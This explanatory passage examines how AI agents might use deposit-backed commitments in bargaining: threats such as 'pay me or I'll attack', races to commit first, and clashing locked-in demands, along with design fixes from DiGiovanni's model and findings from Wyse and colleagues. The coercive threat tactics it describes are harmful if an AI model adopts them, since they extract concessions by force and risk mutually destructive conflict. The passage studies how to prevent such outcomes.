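An agent that can bind itself to keep a truce can also bind itself to fight unless the other agent gives it points. Suppose A leaves a large deposit that it forfeits if it holds back without receiving 1.5 points a round from B. If B refuses, both attack and get 1 point each. If B agrees, both hold back, and B keeps 1.5 points while A gets 4.5, so B should agree. Without the deposit, B could refuse and expect A to back down, since fighting would also leave A 2 points a round worse off than a truce with no transfer.

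B could have made the same threat if it had moved first, so both agents have a reason to try to commit first. If each commits before it learns what the other has done, neither can back down without losing its deposit, and they fight even though both would prefer almost any deal. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes how this could happen between advanced AIs that can make commitments people can't. For example, one might lock in a demand for 70% of a resource while the other locks in a demand for half.

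DiGiovanni's model also allows ways to avoid this. An agent can commit to a rule instead of a fixed demand, so that its behaviour depends on what the other agent has committed to. It can also keep its first demand separate from a second layer that renegotiates if the two agents' demands are incompatible. Splitting the difference would be a poor fallback, because it would reward whichever agent had asked for more. An agent can also refuse to find out what the other has committed to, so that a threat can't influence it. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, because the other agent may do the same.

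The third party that holds the deposits could also help by accepting forfeits for attacking but not for holding back. This would rule out A's threat, although A could look for a less careful third party. The deposit holder could also make commitments take effect only once both sides have signed. Committing first would then bring no advantage, and "pay me or I'll attack" would again be unenforceable.

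The two sides remain unequal despite these limits. In Wyse and colleagues' games, a player that could reach the goal alone gained an average of 7.4 points from contracts in which it had told its partner to take the offer or leave it. Its threat to walk away was believable without a commitment device because it could reach the goal without a deal.
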